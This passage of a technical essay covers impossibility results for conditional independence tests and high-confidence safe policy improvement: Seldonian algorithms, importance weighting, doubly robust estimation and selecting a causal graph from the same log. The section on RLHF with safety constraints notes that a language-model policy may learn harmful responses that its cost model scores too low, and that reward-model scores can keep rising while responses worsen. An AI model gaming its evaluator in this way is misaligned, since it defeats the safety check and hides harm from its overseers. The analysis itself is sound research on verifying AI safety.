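A test can use enough digits to reach any particular one, but the theorem requires validity under every null distribution, and for every test there is a null distribution that puts the information further out. Shah and Peters show how to construct one from any dependent distribution. They cut off the binary expansions of X and Z at some distant place and append the digits of X to those of Z. The new Z is almost equal to the old one, but it now contains X, so X gives no further information about Y once Z is known. They then add a little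 noise so that the new distribution has a density. Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, reach the same conclusion by a different proof. They show that moving the observations by arbitrarily small distances can turn any continuous distribution on a bounded range into a conditionally independent one.

In their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) give a much shorter proof that does not use digits. They credit it to Kim and colleagues.

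1. Start with any distribution in which Z is continuous, however strongly X and Y depend on each other.
2. Draw a very large number M of observations from it and treat them as a complete population. All M values of Z are different, so within this population Z determines both X and Y. They are therefore conditionally independent.
3. Draw n observations from the population, with replacement. Since the null hypothesis is true of the population, a valid test rejects with probability at most α.
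4. If no member of the population comes up twice, these n observations are just like n fresh draws from the original distribution. The chance of a repeat is at most n(n − 1)/(2M).

The test therefore rejects with probability at most α + n(n − 1)/(2M) under the original distribution. With a thousand observations and a population of a billion, the extra term is about 0.0005, and it shrinks toward zero as M grows. This version requires slightly more of the test than Shah and Peters do, because the test must also be valid for finite populations, which have no density.

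A dependent distribution can be far from every conditionally independent one. Shah and Peters found an example in which the probability of some event differs by at least 1/24, whichever conditionally independent distribution is used for comparison. In the example with the fortieth digit, the event "X equals the fortieth digit of Z" has probability 1, compared with one half in the coin-toss version. But that event reveals the dependence only in this one distribution. If X equals the fiftieth digit instead, a different event is needed, and a test's rejection rule has to be fixed in advance, without knowing which digit matters.

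### Why a few repeated values are enough

When Z takes only a few values, shuffling works again if the analyst groups the observations by Z and shuffles X only within each group. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this test is valid for every distribution. For a Z with finitely or countably many values, Sutherland constructs a test with a finite-sample level that also detects any fixed dependence given enough data. The test allots an error of α/2 to the first value of Z that appears, α/4 to the second, α/8 to the third and so on, so the total is at most α.

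The nine-machine ring has finitely many states, so the theorem does not count against the certificate that Simão and Spaan built for it. But the assumption of finitely many states now looks much more important, because the structure could not be learned without it.

Even when Z has only finitely many values, a valid test can have little power if those values rarely repeat. An exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues bounds the power in this case by α plus the probability that any value occurs twice in the data. One thermometer with 100 possible readings produces plenty of repeats, but ten such thermometers have 10²⁰ possible joint readings. If these were all equally likely, the probability of a repeat in a log of a million steps would be about five in a billion, and a valid test would have almost exactly the power of the random rule. Real readings cluster, and two thermometers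 in one room mostly agree, so repeats would be more common in practice. But a state description with many coarse variables can still be as hard to condition on as a single continuous variable.

Rounding makes values repeat, but independence given the rounded value is not the same as independence given the exact value. Suppose two machines fail independently given the exact temperature, each with probability 0.1 in the lower half of some temperature band and 0.3 in the upper half. An analyst who records only the band finds that each machine fails 20% of the time. If the failures were independent given the band, both machines would fail together 4% of the time. The actual figure is 5%, the average of 1% and 9%, so the failures are dependent given the band. Narrower bands reduce the discrepancy only if the failure probabilities change gradually with temperature, which is an assumption about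 the distribution.

### Settling for a pointwise guarantee

The impossibility may come from requiring a uniform level, since most practical tests guarantee only a pointwise one. The t-test, which checks whether a distribution has mean zero, has a pointwise level for all distributions with finite variance and eventually detects any nonzero mean. Statisticians use it even though Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no test with a uniform level has any useful power over the same distributions. If testing conditional independence were similar, there would be a consistent test, meaning one with a pointwise level whose power rises to 1 against every dependent distribution.

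Two groups of researchers published claims to have one. Györfi and Walk did so in 2012, but Neykov and colleagues found a gap in the proof, which treats X and Y as independent within a whole bin of Z values. As with the temperature bands, independence at each exact value does not imply independence within the bin. The other claim, by Zhang and colleagues in 2011, concerns a popular kernel-based test. Sutherland found that their proof sketch applies a property of the exact conditional averages to estimates of them. One of the sketch's authors confirmed the gap and did not know how to close it.

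Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*, then proved that no test that uses finite-precision measurements is consistent if no distribution is excluded. They left open the case where every distribution has a density. Sutherland settled that case in September 2026, for finite-precision tests and all others. For every test with pointwise level α, and every ε > 0, there is a dependent distribution against which the test's power in the limit is at most α + ε, so no test is consistent against all alternatives.

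The proof builds one conditionally independent distribution that causes false alarms at larger and larger sample sizes. It divides the range of Z into slabs and makes X and Y conditionally dependent in one of them. If the test is consistent, it rejects with high probability at some sample size n₁. The proof then replaces the dependence with a conditionally independent pattern that alternates so quickly with Z that the test rejects almost as often at n₁. Next it makes X and Y conditionally dependent in another slab, whose probability is so small that it hardly affects samples of size n₁. The test needs a larger sample, n₂, to detect this dependence, which the proof then replaces in the same way. After infinitely many rounds, X and Y are conditionally independent in every slab, but the test still rejects with high probability at n₁, n₂ and so on, which violates its pointwise level.

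The proof also holds for well-behaved distributions. It assumes only that the test keeps its level over distributions with a continuous density and conditional probabilities that vary continuously with Z, and the dependent distributions can have smooth densities. The proof works because there is no common limit on how fast the conditional probabilities may change.

Sutherland also proves a positive result, and it marks a real difference from the uniform case. There is a measure of conditional dependence, Δ, that equals zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent, and it can be estimated consistently for every distribution. Choose a threshold τ and reject with probability

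α + (1 − α) · min(1, estimated Δ / τ).

Under independence, the estimate goes to zero and the rejection probability goes to α. Under any dependence, the rejection probability goes to a higher limit, which is 1 if Δ is at least τ. With α = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, a dependence of Δ = 0.01 gives a limiting power of 0.145. So a test's limiting power can exceed its level under any dependence, though for some distributions only very slightly. Lowering τ as the data accumulate would make the test consistent, but the test would then lose its pointwise level.

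These results are of little use to an operator who needs a certificate now. The estimate of Δ converges for every distribution, but at no guaranteed speed, so the operator can't attach an error rate to it, however long the log. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) describes a recent extension of the hardness result to tests that the analyst may check after every new observation. Such tests can't guarantee useful power against all alternatives either, even if they must run for an arbitrarily large number of observations before stopping.

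### The direction a certificate needs

In all these results the null hypothesis is independence, so a rejection indicates dependence. A certificate that uses structure needs evidence of independence, because it saves data by leaving arrows out of the graph. Methods that build a graph from conditional independence tests typically leave an arrow out when the test fails to reject, but failing to reject does not certify independence. By the theorem, when X and Y are dependent given a continuous Z, a valid test at level 0.05 fails to reject at least 95% of the time. An analyst who takes that outcome as proof of independence will be wrong in at least 95% of such tests, so the structure's share of the error budget, δ_structure, is at least 0.95.

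To certify that X and Y are independent given Z, a test must take dependence given Z, rather than independence, as its null hypothesis, and reject it with probability at most α whenever it is true. A rejection would then serve as the certificate of independence.

No test can reliably establish exact independence from data, because some dependent distributions are almost indistinguishable from independent ones. Suppose X and Y are independent, but each observation then has a one-in-a-million chance of being replaced by one from a source in which they are linked. X and Y are now dependent, but with a thousand observations the replacement changes any test's rejection probability by at most 0.001, and this change shrinks toward zero as replacements become rarer. A test that rejects dependence with probability at most α under every dependent distribution must therefore also reject it with probability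 at most α under the independent one, so it almost never certifies independence, even when X and Y are independent. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this kind of obstacle with the question of whether a coin's probability of heads is a rational number. No number of tosses can settle this, because rational and irrational numbers lie arbitrarily close together.

This argument also applies to the ring, since it doesn't need a continuous Z. It matters little there, however, because Simão and Spaan's certificate needs only approximate independence. The sensible null hypothesis is therefore that X influences Y by at least some stated amount, and in the ring, data can reject that. To check machine 2's influence on machine 5 under one action, the operator compares steps with machine 2 up and steps with machine 2 down for each of the eight configurations of machines 4, 5 and 6, which means estimating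 16 probabilities. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,293 observations for each are enough to estimate all 16 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the paired estimates agree, machine 2 changes machine 5's chances by at most 0.1.

When Z is continuous, even this weaker certificate cannot be obtained. The derivation below does not come from a published paper, but it hides information in digits, as Shah and Peters do, and its approximation step resembles one of Sutherland's.

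Let X be a fair bit and let Z be uniform between 0 and 1, independent of X. Let Y equal X if the m-th binary digit of Z is 0, and 1 − X otherwise. Call this distribution Q(m). Given Z, X determines Y, so the dependence is as strong as it can be. Let P be the distribution in which X and Y are independent fair bits and Z is independent of the pair. The claim is that, as m grows, any fixed test on n observations behaves under Q(m) as it does under P.

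1. Consider first a test that uses only the first k digits of each Z, where k is smaller than m. The m-th digit is a fair coin toss, independent of X and of the first k digits. If a fair coin decides whether to flip X, the result is a fair bit independent of X. The data that this test uses therefore have exactly the same distribution under Q(m) and P, and it rejects equally often under both.
2. A general test may use all the digits. But for any η > 0, however small, there is some k and some test using only k digits that gives a different verdict on at most a share η of the data sets drawn from P. (This is the standard fact that simple sets made of boxes can approximate any measurable set.)
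3. Each single observation is either impossible under Q(m) or twice as likely as under P. A data set of n observations is therefore at most 2ⁿ times as likely, and the two tests disagree on at most a share 2ⁿη of the data sets drawn from Q(m).
4. For every m greater than k, the general test's rejection probabilities under Q(m) and P thus differ by at most (2ⁿ + 1)η. Since n is fixed and η can be as small as one likes, the difference goes to zero as m grows.

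Now suppose the test is valid, meaning that it wrongly certifies independence with probability at most α under every Q(m). Then it also certifies independence with probability at most α under P, even though P is the easiest possible case, with all three variables independent. So when the structural assumption is exactly true, an operator with a log of any length would still get the certificate no more often than if it were issued at random with probability α.

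The two constructions with digits are mirror images.

| | X and Y both equal the m-th digit of Z | The m-th digit of Z decides whether Y equals X or its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Given the exact Z | X and Y are independent | X determines Y |
| In n observations, for large m | X always equals Y, and Z looks irrelevant | X, Y and Z look independent |
| What it rules out | A valid test that detects dependence | A valid test that certifies independence |

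The argument extends beyond fair bits to other distributions in which X and Y are independent given Z, wherever Z leaves Y uncertain. The far digits of Z can serve as a random number generator that produces Y with the right probabilities, while X shifts the generator's output. Strongly dependent distributions are therefore dense around the independent ones, meaning that for each independent distribution, some sequence of strongly dependent ones approaches it so closely that any fixed test's rejection probability converges to its value there. If that probability is at most α throughout the sequence, it is at most α in the limit.

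Another exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues concerns whether data can ever establish that X and Y are independent, with no third variable involved. When X is continuous, no valid test can reject even the extreme hypothesis that Y is an exact function of X, although Y may be pure noise. This is again because no value of X repeats, so some function always fits the data perfectly. For finite-precision measurements, Boeken and colleagues consider tests of both independence and dependence. They prove that a consistent test can control its error under a hypothesis only if the set of distributions satisfying it is closed, meaning that it contains all its limits. When Z is continuous and the distributions are unrestricted, distributions in which X and Y are independent given Z can converge to one in which they are dependent given Z, and the reverse can also happen, so neither set is closed.

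### How far the result reaches

These theorems allow for every possible distribution, so once the analyst fixes a test, the proof can construct a distribution that defeats it. The proofs give no reason to think server rooms behave like these distributions, and it would be very strange if the fortieth digit of a temperature decided whether rebooting a machine worked. The theorems no longer apply if the analyst rules out such cases, for example by assuming that probabilities change gradually with temperature. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) likewise concludes that useful power requires some additional assumption. The theorems show that such an assumption is needed, but they don't show that every such assumption is unreasonable.

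It also explains less about practice than one might expect. He and colleagues studied why a common family of tests goes wrong on ordinary data, and they traced the problem to estimation error, not hidden digits. These tests first estimate how X and Y each vary with Z and then look for an association in what remains. Errors in the first step leave traces of Z in both remainders, which show up as a false dependence. The difficulty lies entirely in estimating the true averages of X and Y given Z. If the analyst knew them, a simple test would be valid at every sample size and would eventually detect any fixed dependence.

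For structure learning, such false alarms are the less dangerous mistake. They add unneeded arrows, so the certificate requires more data but remains valid. But the same tests can also miss real dependence. He and colleagues found that the tests' power to detect it depends heavily on how they compare different values of Z, and that settings chosen to increase power tend to produce more false alarms. An operator who tunes a test to avoid unneeded arrows may therefore leave out real ones.

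A further limit matters more for certificates, which are about a policy's value. That value is an average, and hidden dependence can leave it almost unchanged. Suppose that in the distribution Q(m), X is the decision to reboot a machine, Z is the room temperature on a scale from 0 to 1, and Y is whether the machine works at the next step. If m = 40, the fortieth digit of Z determines whether rebooting fixes the machine or breaks it. An analyst wrongly assumes that the machine works half the time whether or not it is rebooted, and evaluates a new policy that reboots whenever the temperature is below some cutoff. Below the cutoff, temperatures at which rebooting helps alternate with temperatures at which it hurts, in equal strips less than a trillionth of the scale wide. The same is true of not rebooting above the cutoff. The machine therefore works half the time, to within one part in a trillion,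 so the analyst's value is correct for every practical purpose.

The false assumption makes the operator miss a policy that could keep the machine working all the time by using the fortieth digit, but it doesn't make a safety certificate false. So being unable to certify the structure does not by itself rule out certifying the value.

The cancellation requires the temperatures under the new policy to be spread over the strips, as they were in the log. If the new policy also controls the cooling and holds the room at exactly one temperature, the fortieth digit is the same at every step, and rebooting either always works or always fails. The success rate estimated from the log, where temperatures varied, would still be one half, and a certificate based on it could be badly wrong.

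## The view that structure may guide the search but not the certificate

The third view holds that the operator may use a learned graph freely to look for a better policy, but the final check must remain valid even if the graph is wrong. Such a check is possible because a certificate is a claim about a policy's value, which the operator can estimate without any graph, from the logged rewards and the probabilities with which the baseline chose its actions.

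### Splitting the log

High-confidence policy improvement, the method of Thomas and colleagues, first divides the log into two sets of episodes, where an episode is one run of the process from start to finish. It uses one fifth of the episodes, the training set, to choose a single candidate policy. It then uses the other four fifths, the test set, to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value. If the bound reaches the user's standard, the algorithm returns the candidate. If not, it returns "No Solution Found" and the baseline stays in place.

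Any learning method may supply the candidate. The operator could run one of Simão and Spaan's structure learners on the training set with thresholds far below those the theorem requires, and could even drop the rule about copying the baseline. Once the training set is fixed, the candidate is fixed and the test episodes are independent of it, so the lower bound exceeds the candidate's true value with probability at most δ. Since this holds for every possible training set, it holds overall. A wrong graph may produce a poor candidate, but it can't raise the chance of approving a bad one above δ, so the error budget no longer needs the term δ_structure.

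The guarantee covers one test. For it to cover five attempts on the same test set, each attempt would have to use δ/5, by the union bound. Thomas and colleagues also describe a version that runs repeatedly and reuses old test data. They acknowledge that later candidates then depend partly on the data used to test them. They expect the effect to be small compared with the slack in the bound, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

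Their test compares the bound with a fixed number, which in their experiments was an estimate of the baseline's value. If that estimate is too low by chance, a policy worse than the baseline can pass. A test that estimates the difference in value between the two policies avoids this problem.

In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, turned the method into a general framework that also covers prediction and classification. The user chooses a measure g of undesirable behaviour, with positive values meaning unacceptable, and the algorithm a must satisfy

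Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. For reinforcement learning, their g is the difference between the new policy and the old one on whatever harm the user specifies. As UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, an overview of this research, explains, the algorithm has to be able to return "No Solution Found" because a user may ask for something impossible, or for more confidence than the data can support.

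The main demonstration for sequential decisions was insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, in a detailed simulator of human metabolism. A new dosing rule could not make low blood sugar more common. Over 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a rule that violated this constraint, and it found improvements with one to five months of simulated data. A standard algorithm often returned rules that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised it. The framework doesn't protect against harms that the user didn't think to specify.

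### Weighting logged episodes

The test has to estimate the value of a policy that nobody has run. It does so by importance weighting, which multiplies each logged return R by how much more likely the new policy was than the baseline to take the logged actions:

weighted return = R × [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_base(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T | s_T) / π_base(a_T | s_T)]

The average of these weighted returns over all episodes is the estimate.

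Suppose each episode is a single choice between two actions, A and B. The baseline takes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the candidate reverses these probabilities. A succeeds half the time and B three quarters of the time, and each success earns a reward of 1. The baseline's value is therefore 0.55 and the candidate's is 0.70, but the operator knows neither success rate. In a log of 1,000 baseline episodes that matches the probabilities exactly, A succeeds 400 times and B 150 times. Each success with A has weight 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each success with B has weight 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted total is 100 + 600 = 700, or 0.70 per episode.

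The estimate is correct on average because the environment's transition probabilities cancel. The probability of an episode is the product of these and the policy's action probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they drop out of the ratio, and the operator doesn't need to know them. The shared power supply that made the factored model wrong does not bias the estimate, because joint failures reduce the logged returns as often as they really occur. The method also works with a continuous room temperature, since no state has to recur.

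### From an average to a lower bound

An average of 0.70 isn't yet a certificate, because another log would have given another average. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound for independent values that lie in a range of width b:

lower bound = average − b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

In the example, weighted returns lie between 0 and 4. With n = 1,000 test episodes and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.70 − 0.155 = 0.545. If the standard is the baseline's value of 0.55, the candidate narrowly fails, although it is much better than the baseline. With 2,000 episodes and the same average, the bound would be 0.59 and the candidate would pass.

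Over several decisions, the largest possible weight can be enormous, which makes Hoeffding's bound useless. Thomas and colleagues therefore use an inequality that replaces every weighted return above a cap c with c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is still a lower bound on the true value, provided returns are never negative. The algorithm chooses c on a twentieth of the data and computes the bound on the rest.

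Hoeffding's inequality and the capped version are exact, meaning that they hold at every sample size, whatever the shape of the distribution. Two common alternatives are approximate. Student's t-test treats the average as normally distributed. In the example, it gives a lower bound of about 0.63, so the candidate would pass with 1,000 episodes. The bootstrap estimates how much the average varies by resampling the data, here 2,000 times. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use these methods "semi-safe", and the 2019 framework's term is "quasi-Seldonian".

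The approximate methods need much less data. On Mountain Car, a standard control task, the exact version could certify an improvement with 900 episodes, while bootstrap versions needed as few as 50 in some of the experiments. Every version's error rate on Mountain Car stayed below 0.6%, against a permitted 5%, and no version made errors on the other two tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) reports a million trials of a harder test, which used a distribution with a long upper tail, similar to that of weighted returns. The exact bound never failed. The t-test's error rate began well below 5% and approached it as the sample grew, and the bootstrap's was somewhat above 5%.

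The t-test did well here partly because of the direction of the test. A small sample usually misses the rare, very large weights, so the average comes out too low, which is safe for a lower bound on value but dangerous for an upper bound on harm. Suppose the baseline takes some action once in a thousand episodes, the candidate always takes it, and it always causes harm. A log of 500 episodes has a 61% chance of not containing the action at all. Every weighted harm is then zero, the sample has no variance, and the t-test's upper bound on the candidate's harm is exactly zero. The real error rate is therefore at least 61%, even with δ = 0.05. Stating the same requirement as a lower bound on the probability of no harm fixes this, because the estimate from such a log is then zero and the candidate fails.

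### What the test still assumes

The test doesn't use a graph, but it does need some assumptions.

- Independent episodes. The operator's network never restarts, so the log is one long episode. Cutting it into weeks doesn't make the pieces independent, because a machine that is down on Sunday night is still down on Monday.
- Known action probabilities. The baseline must choose at random, and the log must contain the probabilities it used. A human operator's decisions don't come with such figures.
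- Bounded returns. Hoeffding's inequality needs upper and lower limits, and the capped version needs returns that can't be negative.
- Stationarity, including the same starting conditions after the update as in the log.

The first of these assumptions is itself an independence assumption, and data alone can't fully establish it. But the operator can do a lot to make it true, for example by resetting the whole network every night. The operator can also have a computer randomise the baseline's actions and define the reward so that it is bounded. The best argument for the third view is that most of its assumptions concern things the operator controls. The last assumption is an exception, but certificates based on structure need it too.

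### Using a learned model inside the test

The separation between search and certificate doesn't have to be complete. A learned model can make the test more precise without affecting its validity, through a method called doubly robust estimation. Let q(s, a) be the model's prediction of the reward for action a in state s. For a single decision, the estimate from one logged episode is

Σ π_new(a′ | s) q(s, a′) + w · ( r − q(s, a) )

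where the sum runs over all actions a′, r is the logged reward, and w = π_new(a | s) / π_base(a | s) is the usual weight. The first term is the model's own estimate of the new policy's value. The second corrects it using the difference between the actual and predicted reward.

The model's error averages out for the following reason. The baseline takes action a with probability π_base(a | s), so the average of w · q(s, a) over logged actions is

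Σ π_base(a | s) · [π_new(a | s) / π_base(a | s)] · q(s, a) = Σ π_new(a | s) q(s, a)

This equals the first term, so the two cancel for any q, leaving the average of w · r, the ordinary importance-weighted estimate. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this as a control variate, a standard device for reducing variance. It estimates the average of X using X − Y + Z, where Y is correlated with X, and Z has the same average as Y but usually varies less. The cancellation requires known baseline probabilities, a log that covers every action the new policy may take, and a model fitted on other data, such as the training set.

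The table applies three models to the example with actions A and B.

| Model's predicted success rates | Average estimate | Variance per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None (importance weighting only) | 0.70 | 1.94 |
| Correct: A 0.5, B 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Badly wrong: A 1, B 0 | 0.70 | 2.18 |

A bad model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. A good model can change whether the candidate passes because, unlike Hoeffding's inequality, the inequality behind the capped bound takes the variance into account. With 1,000 episodes and no cap, the latter inequality gives a lower bound of 0.546 without a model, so the candidate fails, and 0.598 with the correct model, so the candidate passes. An operator can therefore use a factored model with a learned graph inside the test and benefit from the graph to the extent that it is accurate.

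*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the doubly robust correction on a policy that generates N responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. The method estimates the true reward of the chosen responses from a log with one observed reward per prompt. In simulations with a deliberately distorted reward model, 95% confidence intervals based on the model alone never contained the true value, while intervals with the correction contained it about 94% of the time. The method keeps the original policy if no value of N has a positive lower bound on its improvement. Its guarantee is approximate because it holds only in the limit of large samples.

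### Long horizons and missing actions

The weights multiply over the steps of an episode, and this is the method's greatest weakness. To isolate the effect, suppose that every episode has a return of exactly 1 under any policy, so that all the variation comes from the weights. Suppose also that the action probabilities are the same at every step. The weight at each step averages 1. If v is the average of its square, the weighted return over T steps has variance

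v^T − 1

For the candidate that reverses the baseline's 0.8 and 0.2, v = 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25. For a much smaller change, from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4, v is 1.04. The number of episodes needed to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.05 is the variance divided by 0.0025.

| Steps per episode | Episodes needed, small change | Episodes needed, large change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 900 |
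| 10 | 192 | 53 million |
| 40 | 1,520 | about 10²³ |
| 100 | 19,800 | about 6 × 10⁵³ |

Simão and Spaan used 40-step episodes for Stock-Trading. In a typical episode of that length, the baseline takes action A 32 times and action B eight times, so the weight for the large change is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The estimate from almost every log would be near zero, though the candidate's true value is 1. The test remains safe, but it will practically never approve the candidate.

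Better estimators help up to a point. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) mostly uses an estimator that weights the reward at each step only by the decisions up to that step. This removes irrelevant variation from later decisions, and the estimate is still correct on average. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extends the model-based correction to sequences of decisions. Its hardness results include a lower bound on the variance of unbiased estimators. Its own estimator matches that bound in certain cases, so no unbiased estimator could have lower variance there.

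Actions missing from the log are a more basic problem, because more data won't help. If the candidate would reboot machine 7 while machine 2 is down, which the operator's rule never does, the log contains no episodes with this step, and the estimate leaves out the returns from such episodes. When returns can't be negative, this makes the estimate too low on average. That is safe, but the new action can't raise the estimate, however good it is.

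The operator's rule involves no randomness, so the log contains no departures from it. This also limits the doubly robust method, which has no logged rewards to correct the model's prediction for a missing action. A certificate that assumes structure has the advantage here because it can use logged reboots from other states. To use the third view's test, the operator would first have to randomise the old rule, at least occasionally, and collect a new log.

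### Staying close to the baseline

The weights depend on how far the candidate departs from the baseline, so one can choose candidates that are more likely to pass the test. Thomas and colleagues search among mixtures of the baseline and a new policy. In an equal mixture, an action that the baseline takes with probability 0.4 must have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm chooses the mixing proportion by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on one part of the training set and checking on another. On Mountain Car, this reduced the data that the exact version needed from 900 episodes to 400.

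Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit the ratio directly. They start with an optimised policy and data from a safe one, and use the data to cap how much more likely the deployed policy can make any action than the safe policy does. Their guarantee holds for finite samples and requires neither a correct model of the environment nor knowledge of how the optimised policy was trained. However, it controls the expected loss, averaged over both the calibration data and future cases, rather than giving a bound that holds with confidence 1 − δ. It also assumes that the environment doesn't change and that replacing one data point has little effect on the calibration.

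Another approach is to depart from the baseline only where the evidence is strong. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for single decisions between two options, such as whether to treat a patient. The algorithm first uses half of the training data to find the best-performing policy and all the others that perform nearly as well. It turns each of these others into a policy that abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one. The algorithm then uses the other half of the data to choose among the abstaining policies, with a small bonus p for each abstention. The chosen policy, with the baseline filling in wherever it abstains, is the candidate for a held-out test.

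A larger bonus gives a more cautious candidate. The algorithm tries several bonuses in turn (0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 in the experiments) and returns the first candidate with a positive lower bound on its improvement. Because there are k candidates, each test uses an error rate of δ/k. With five candidates and δ = 0.05, the estimated improvement must be at least 2.33 standard errors above zero, compared with 1.64 for a single candidate. The bound assumes a normal distribution, so it is approximate.

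Like baseline bootstrapping, this method uses the old policy where the data are weak. But baseline bootstrapping relies on its rule for when to copy the old policy to make the new policy safe, so a mistake in that rule can invalidate the certificate. Here, abstention only improves the candidate's chances of passing the held-out test, which still limits the error if the abstention rule is badly designed.

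The experiments used synthetic data with known action probabilities. Sawarni and colleagues compared their abstention method with two versions of high-confidence policy improvement, one using finite-sample intervals and one using a t-test, and with a simpler method that tests the policy with the best estimated performance. Across more than 2,000 repetitions, the abstention method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time, which is the limit it guarantees. The simpler method did better with 500 observations or fewer. With 1,000 or more, the abstention method found improvements most often and had the largest average gain among accepted policies.

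These results are encouraging for single decisions, where the weights do not multiply. They measure the error rate less precisely than the total suggests, because each setting had only 100 repetitions. A method with a true error rate of 10% would show five errors or fewer in about 6% of such batches. The paper also covers the case where the baseline's probabilities are unknown and the learner has to estimate both them and the rewards. The extra error then depends on the product of the two estimation errors, which is small if both estimates are reasonably good. That they will be is again an assumption about what can be learned from data.

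### When the measure of harm is learned

A held-out test is only as good as the quantity it measures. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) applies the Seldonian framework to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually starts with people comparing pairs of responses. Developers use these comparisons to train a model that scores responses, then train the language model to produce high-scoring ones. The paper uses two scoring models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness.

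The algorithm splits the prompts in the usual way. It uses one part to train a candidate to be helpful while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the candidate's average cost below a threshold. On the held-out prompts, it computes an upper confidence bound on that average cost, using a t-test in the main version and Hoeffding's inequality in an alternative. If the bound is above the threshold, it returns "No Solution Found". The guarantee assumes that prompts after deployment come from the same distribution as these prompts.

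The safety test measures the cost model's scores, and no human judges the candidate's responses. Because g is defined as the cost model's average score, the proof can correctly treat each score as an unbiased estimate of g. The theorem therefore guarantees only a low average score. Concluding that people would find the responses harmless requires assuming that the cost model agrees with people on the new policy's responses. That assumption was learned from data, and δ doesn't include the chance that it is wrong.

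Holding out prompts doesn't solve this, because the cost model used in training also scores the responses to the held-out prompts. The candidate may have learned to produce harmful responses that this model scores too low. Chittepu and colleagues describe the same problem for reward models, whose scores can keep rising while the responses get worse.

The threshold has a further problem. They train the cost model only on differences, with the probability that people judge response y more harmful than y′ given by

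1 / ( 1 + exp( −[C(x, y) − C(x, y′)] ) )

where C is the cost and x the prompt. Adding 5 to every cost leaves all these probabilities unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't determine which score separates harmful from harmless responses, yet the main experiments put the threshold at zero. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, has extra training terms that push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these out.

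Their experiments check the statistical part of the guarantee. In 30 trials with a small language model and δ = 0.1, the algorithm never returned a model that violated the constraint on a large held-out set. With no failures in 30 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence), just under the 10% that δ allows. But the held-out check used the same cost model as the algorithm. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would have stopped a bad one. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, judged by a GPT-4-class model, the new method's responses were rated less harmful than those of Safe RLHF in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. This is some independent evidence that the method helps, but it doesn't certify a level of harm.

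The doubly robust idea suggests a repair. A language model can answer test prompts without being deployed, so the test needs no importance weights. People could judge a random sample of the candidate's responses as harmful or harmless, and the cost model could predict harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, for both the sample and a much larger set. The average difference between the judgements and the predictions on the sample could then correct the average prediction over the larger set. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 600 human judgements alone would give a 95% confidence upper bound 0.05 above the observed rate of harm. An accurate cost model would reduce the number of judgements needed, and the bound would remain valid even if the model were inaccurate. The insulin algorithm's interface is closer to this approach, because a medical researcher could label logged blood-sugar traces directly as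 acceptable or not, as UMass Amherst describes it.

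## The view that a certificate must hold under every structure the data leave open

The held-out test needs a baseline that chose its actions at random, but many logs come from fixed rules or from people. The operator then needs a causal graph to work out what a new policy would do. Usually, an algorithm picks one graph from the log, and the operator estimates effects as if that graph were known. A log usually fits several graphs, however, so according to the fourth view, a policy should get a certificate only if it passes under all of them.

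### Picking a graph and estimating from the same log

In *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery*, Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues (2022) generated unrelated variables and ran greedy equivalence search, a standard algorithm that adds and removes arrows as long as a score improves. They picked an arrow at random from the resulting graph and computed a 95% confidence interval for its effect from the same data. The true effect was always zero, and the interval should have missed it at most 5% of the time. Over 1,000 repetitions, the error rate with five variables exceeded 5% when the sample was small. With ten variables, it exceeded 5% even with 10,000 observations. In a second experiment, where many of the variables did affect one another, the pattern was similar but less extreme.

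A rough calculation explains the result. Under this score, the algorithm adds an arrow between two unrelated variables if their estimated association is more than √(ln n) standard errors from zero, which is 3.03 for n = 10,000. Chance produces an estimate that large for only 0.24% of unrelated pairs, but ten variables form 45 pairs, so the probability of at least one false arrow is about 10%. A 95% interval excludes zero whenever the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors away, so the interval for every false arrow excludes the true value of zero.

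Splitting the sample removes this bias. Gradu and colleagues instead use the whole log for both steps and add noise to the choice of graph:

1. Score how well each candidate graph fits, with a cap so that no single observation can change a score by more than τ.
2. Add random noise to each score, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 2τ/ε.
3. Choose the graph with the highest noisy score.
4. Compute the usual interval for that graph, but at a stricter error rate than the target α:

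α̃ = (α − γ) · exp( −nε²/2 − ε√( n ln(2/γ) / 2 ) )

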